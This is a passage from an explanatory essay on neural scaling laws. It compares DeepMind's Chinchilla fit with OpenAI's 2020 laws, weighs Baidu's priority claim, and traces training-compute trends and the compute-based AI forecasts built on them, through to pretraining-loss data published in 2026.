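Hoffmann and colleagues cited neither Rosenfeld nor Hestness. They derived the formula from a standard way of dividing error into three parts: the unpredictability of text itself, the gap between a perfect predictor and the best Transformer of size N, and the gap left by training on limited data. They credited Kaplan and colleagues with being the first to show a predictable relationship between model size and loss over many orders of magnitude. OpenAI's range was wider, but Rosenfeld and colleagues had already varied model size by a factor of about 4,000. D also means something slightly different in the two papers, because Rosenfeld and colleagues trained their networks on the same data many times, while DeepMind used nearly all of its data only once.

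The formula shows why Gopher was a poor use of compute. The model-size term adds only about 0.05 to its predicted loss, while the data term adds 0.25. For Chinchilla, the two terms are 0.08 and 0.16, which lowers the predicted loss from 1.99 to 1.94. Under the balance condition, even Chinchilla was somewhat too large, since this fit put the best size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 billion parameters.

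DeepMind's exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 look very different from OpenAI's 0.076 and 0.095, but much of the difference comes from the irreducible term. With unlimited data, the DeepMind formula predicts a loss of 2.46 at 100 million parameters and 2.04 at a billion. A pure power law through those two points would have an exponent of 0.08, close to OpenAI's 0.076. Between 100 billion and a trillion parameters, the exponent would be only 0.01. The two formulas can therefore give similar losses for models of the size OpenAI trained but very different ones for much larger models.

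#### Why OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Researchers usually lower the learning rate gradually towards the planned end of a run, which improves the loss late in training. OpenAI had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for most of its models. Partway through such a run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than in a run planned to end there. This makes training on less data look less effective than it is. Most of OpenAI's models were also much smaller than DeepMind's, and the best model size does not follow a straight line as compute grows.

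Two studies from 2024, summarized in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025), found other causes. Pearce and Song traced much of the gap to OpenAI's parameter counts, which left out the embedding parameters. These form the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The table holds about 39% of the parameters in the smallest DeepMind model but only 1% in the largest. Leaving it out makes small models look much smaller than they are, so the best model size appears to grow faster with compute. Porian and colleagues attributed the gap to the compute used by the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and optimizer settings that needed to change with scale. They did not list the schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed.

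The DeepMind analysis also had problems. For a model with 67 billion parameters, the search over training curves gave an optimum of 1.5 trillion tokens, but the fitted formula gave 4.1 trillion. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues tried to replicate the fit. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Besiroglu's group found that fixing a problem in the fitting procedure and using unrounded constants made the formula consistent with the other two methods.

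Schaeffer and colleagues found another discrepancy. DeepMind's published parameter counts differed from those a standard formula gives by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter each time. They also deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the ratio but kept it constant as compute grew, whereas adding the same number to every count made the ratio change with compute. These tests are good evidence that the result does not depend on a bookkeeping error, but weaker evidence that the ratio applies to other data, because they all use the same training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a 2024 finding that higher-quality data call for fewer tokens per parameter.

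*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives 20 tokens per parameter as the rule of thumb, but notes that developers deliberately train some models on far more. The rule minimizes only the compute used for training. A smaller model trained on more tokens needs more training compute to reach the same loss, but less compute each time someone uses it.

### Did Baidu discover scaling laws first?

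Dario Amodei, a co-author of OpenAI's 2020 paper, recalled in a podcast that while working on speech recognition at Baidu in late 2014, he noticed that models improved with more data, larger networks and longer training. A press report then revived the question of who discovered scaling laws first. The report survives in a reworded copy, Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China’s Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*

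Amodei is the clearest personal link between Baidu and OpenAI. He co-wrote *Deep Speech 2* at Baidu and later advised the OpenAI project throughout. His recollection suggests that he brought the idea with him, though noticing that larger models do better is different from fitting a law. The 2017 Baidu study and the 2020 OpenAI paper have no authors in common.

Baidu has a claim to credit because its 2017 study found power laws in four fields and a rule for model size more than two years before OpenAI's paper. Schaeffer and colleagues name both papers as the foundation of the subject, listing Baidu's first. The argument for crediting OpenAI is that its paper went well beyond learning curves, connected loss to compute and showed developers how to allocate their compute. According to the press report, most people credit OpenAI.

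Baidu has a stronger claim than OpenAI to have found scaling laws first, if the term means power laws in data that hold across many fields of deep learning. Baidu did not invent the underlying method, which Cortes and colleagues had used in 1993, and Hestness and colleagues at Baidu cited several earlier measurements. Rosenfeld's group was the first to publish a joint law for data and model size. OpenAI's strongest claim is to the law for compute and the advice that came with it. Developers largely followed that advice, which Chinchilla later overturned. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and Megatron-Turing NLG in 2022, the largest models of the standard design grew from 175 to 530 billion parameters, while their training data stayed at around 300 billion tokens.

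## The growth of training compute and forecasts built on it

A learning curve can show how much data and compute a given accuracy requires. Predicting when models will reach that accuracy also requires measuring how fast the available compute is growing. Baidu's researchers used their learning curves to estimate the data and compute required, and OpenAI measured the growth in compute.

### How much compute a goal requires

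In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) used the power laws from Baidu's 2017 learning curves to calculate how much data it would take to reach target error rates, which they collected from experts and earlier studies. In translation, the target was to cut the share of wrong tokens from 28% to 12%, a factor of 2.33. With an exponent of 0.128, this requires 2.33^(1/0.128), or about 750, times as much data. Since the best model size for translation grew as D^0.68, where D is the amount of data, the model must be 90 times larger.

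| Task | Error at the time | Target | Data | Model size | One pass through the data on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | loss of 3.37 | 2.48 | 100 times | 23 times | 84 years |
| Predicting characters | 1.30 bits | 0.70 bits | 971 times | 456 times | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% | 12% | 750 times | 90 times | 44 years |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% | 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times | 93 days |
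| Image classification | 19.4% | 5% | 81 times | 12 times | 84 days |

The speech figure looks too high, since the listed exponent of 0.291 gives about 20 times the data. The language figures are probably too low, because their targets lie close to estimates of the irreducible error of English text, and the power law leaves that error out.

The times assume a single processor similar to Nvidia's V100. The group estimated that with a leaner LSTM design and 1,024 processors, one pass for the word model would take about six days, ignoring the problem of fitting the model into memory. The original 84 years come to about 390 petaflop/s-days, the unit OpenAI used. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind described in 2017, had already used 1,860.

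### How fast compute was growing

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated the training compute behind 15 results from 2012 to 2017. They chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. They measured compute per model because they thought it would best track how powerful the best models were.

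OpenAI estimated training compute in two ways and illustrated both with AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. One was to count operations. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs per image. Each pair is two operations, and adjusting the parameters triples the total. Over 90 passes through 1.2 million images, this comes to a little under 5 × 10^17 operations, which OpenAI gives as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

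The other method starts from the hardware. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors, each with a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflops (10^15 operations a second). Real programs rarely reach the peak, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed a third of it:

2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 days × 1/3 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two answers differ by 7%, well within the factor of two or three they were aiming for.

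AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is 18 doublings in a little over five years, and the line of best fit through all the results gave a doubling time of 3.4 months. The data in an addendum go back to 1959 and show a doubling time of about two years before 2012. Better chips explained part of the change, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

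Amodei and Hernandez wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth in training compute would stop in the short term, but that cost and physics would eventually limit it. They said past trends could not show how long this one would last, and they gave no date for any capability. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, went further and told a Congressional hearing that he expected the trend to continue for five more years.

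### From a trend to a date

Together, the two kinds of measurement support a general argument for dating AI capabilities:

1. Error falls predictably as training compute grows.
2. The compute in the largest training runs grows at a known rate.
3. Some level of error or compute marks a capability that matters.
4. The capability should therefore arrive at about the time compute reaches that level.

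One pass through the data for the character-prediction target takes about 44,000 petaflop/s-days, or 24 times AlphaGo Zero's compute. With a doubling every 3.4 months, the largest runs would have reached that size in early 2019.

No learning curve gives a compute target for broader goals, such as matching a human adult, so forecasters used estimates of the brain's computation. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, took a median estimate that simulating a brain requires 10^18 operations a second. Eighteen years at that rate comes to about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which OpenAI's trend would have reached within three and a half years. But estimates for brain simulation ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, so the milestone could lie anywhere between 200 and 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, had already passed the lowest figure.

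Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known forecast of this kind. It forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, using six biological comparisons. The lowest was the computation a brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations, and the highest was all the computation in the evolution of nervous systems, about 10^41. For three of the others, Cotra assumed a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain and used measured scaling relations to estimate how much data it would need.

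She combined the six estimates into one weighted probability distribution over the compute required. For each future year, she then estimated how much compute a developer could buy, based on projected spending and hardware prices, and lowered the requirement to allow for better algorithms. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution that lies below that year's compute. Her median year was around 2050.

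The research group Epoch AI later built a model with the same four parts (spending, hardware prices, algorithmic progress and required compute) and named Cotra's report as the most similar work. But Epoch AI's model replaces the biological comparisons with an upper bound on required compute, derived from scaling laws.

### Does faster growth bring capabilities closer?

Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that OpenAI's trend, which many people took to mean that powerful AI would come sooner, could as easily mean that it would come later. The progress from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero was already known, so if it took far more compute than people had assumed, each doubling of compute must have produced less progress than they thought. Someone who had assumed a doubling every two years, and so a sevenfold rise, would have credited the progress to about 3 doublings, when there had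 been 18. Faster growth is also harder to sustain, so one should expect a slowdown sooner, with less progress made by then.

This is a good objection to anyone who simply extrapolates from the trend. It has less force against a forecast with an independent estimate of the compute required, because faster growth then brings the date forward. Garfinkel described this reply in a footnote, but doubted that anyone could convincingly estimate the threshold, show that compute would reach it before growth stalled, and show that compute would then be nearly enough. Cotra attempted this in her report. Scaling laws also let researchers measure the returns to compute. In OpenAI's 2020 law, ten times as much compute reduces the loss by only 11%, but does so reliably.

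### How long could the growth last?

Carey's main objection to the trend was cost. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Because compute was growing much faster than its price was falling, the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment would reach its limit in about four years, and a government willing to spend 1% of American GDP would reach its limit in five or six. Much cheaper specialized chips might add another three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years. His objection mostly doesn't apply to Cotra's forecast, because she projected spending separately and capped it.

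Garfinkel noted another problem, that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects and would imply little if progress depended on the compute available to a typical talented researcher. OpenAI's own post supports this worry, since it listed several important results that had needed little compute. One was the Transformer, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total. Still, the largest runs are the natural ones to measure for predicting when a system will first have a given ability.

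Choosing extreme cases can also distort the growth rate, especially when the most extreme ones come last. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues collected 93 models from 2012 to early 2022 and found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months. For the years OpenAI had covered, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, which broadly agrees with OpenAI's data. Their preferred explanation for the difference was that a separate group of very large, unusually well-funded models appeared in late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go programs. OpenAI had fitted one line through both groups, which made it steeper. Within the large group, compute doubled only about every 11 months.

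If OpenAI's 2018 trend had continued, compute would have doubled 32 times in the 110 months from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to December 2026, and the largest training run today would use roughly 10^33 operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Five years of growth at that rate from DeepMind's Gopher (December 2021, 5.8 × 10^23 operations) gives about 2 × 10^27. The 2018 trend is therefore too high by a factor of about 500,000.

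The trend had already failed by the time DeepMind described Gopher, when extrapolating it gave more than 7,000 times as much compute as Gopher had used. Sevilla's doubling time of 5.7 months is much closer to the later growth rate. Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero at that rate still gives too high a figure for today, about 10^29 operations, because AlphaGo Zero used so much more compute than other models.

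Carey was right that the trend was unaffordable. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero's final training run at about $3 million. Even if the computing a dollar buys had grown 49% a year since then, the rate Epoch AI reports for AI chips since 2023, a run of 10^33 operations would cost more than $400 trillion, several times the world's annual output. Slower growth has proved affordable so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026, which covers far more than one training run, came to almost $10 billion, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year.

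### Does a level of compute mark a capability?

The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls as algorithms improve. Danny Hernandez, who had co-written the 2018 analysis, and Tom Brown measured this at OpenAI in 2020. They found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. An estimate of how many operations a given level of performance requires therefore soon becomes too high.

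Later estimates for language models are higher, and they disagree:

- A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 a year between 2012 and 2023.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into a single scale of ability, found somewhat faster gains, and Epoch AI puts the figure at about 6.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, by tracking the least compute that had yet reached each level of ability.

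A reply in the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objects that the highest estimates depend on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could therefore easily match them with much less compute. This seems a good reason to prefer the lower estimates for progress at the frontier.

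The assumed rate of algorithmic progress strongly affects a forecast. If a capability needs 1,000 times today's compute and compute grows fivefold a year, it is about 4.3 years away. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, it is about 2.5 years away, and if they improve sixfold, about 2 years. Cotra had allowed for such progress but assumed that compute requirements would halve only every two to three years.

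Forecasts based on a level of error have a different weakness, because models with the same loss can have very different abilities. Developers of language models first pretrain them to predict text, then improve them with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results on tasks. Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of the second stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but also scored lower, at 137, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

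A forecaster can reply that loss is still a good guide to models that go through similar later training. Forecasters can also track abilities directly rather than loss. Epoch AI's index of frontier capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A forecast based on steady growth in training compute would have missed that change.

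### Compute and loss in late 2026

Jared Kaplan, first author on OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, has since argued that training compute is a poor measure of capability. He published Anthropic's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in reply to a similar release from OpenAI. According to the fullest secondary account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent gains in ability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run.

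The word "most" makes the statement compatible with Anthropic's biggest models having used more compute, as the forum commentator Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Nesov guesses 3 × 10^26 operations for one of them, which would still be well below the 2 × 10^27 from Epoch AI's growth rate. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If so, compute still drives progress, but much of its effect comes through better algorithms, which the size of one training run does not measure.

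*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written at the independent evaluator METR, reports the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the same held-out sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Since the losses ranged from about 0.9 to 0.76, these declines amount to 2 to 3% and roughly 20% a year. Under OpenAI's 2020 law, fivefold annual growth in compute would reduce the loss by about 8% a year. The comparison is rough because that law describes web text, not code, but it suggests that neither period followed a constant law with steadily growing compute. Improvement on measures of ability did not speed up as much.

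A forum critic, gw (2026), thinks in *gw's Shortform* that the simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once to a model finished around March 2026, so the steep part of the curve is a one-off. But Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster in 2026. By 机器之心's figures, it fell from 0.313 to 0.250 in the three years to April 2026, then to 0.225 by November, about twice the earlier rate. The November figure exaggerates the change somewhat because it comes from an unreleased model, while earlier models entered the series only when Anthropic released them.
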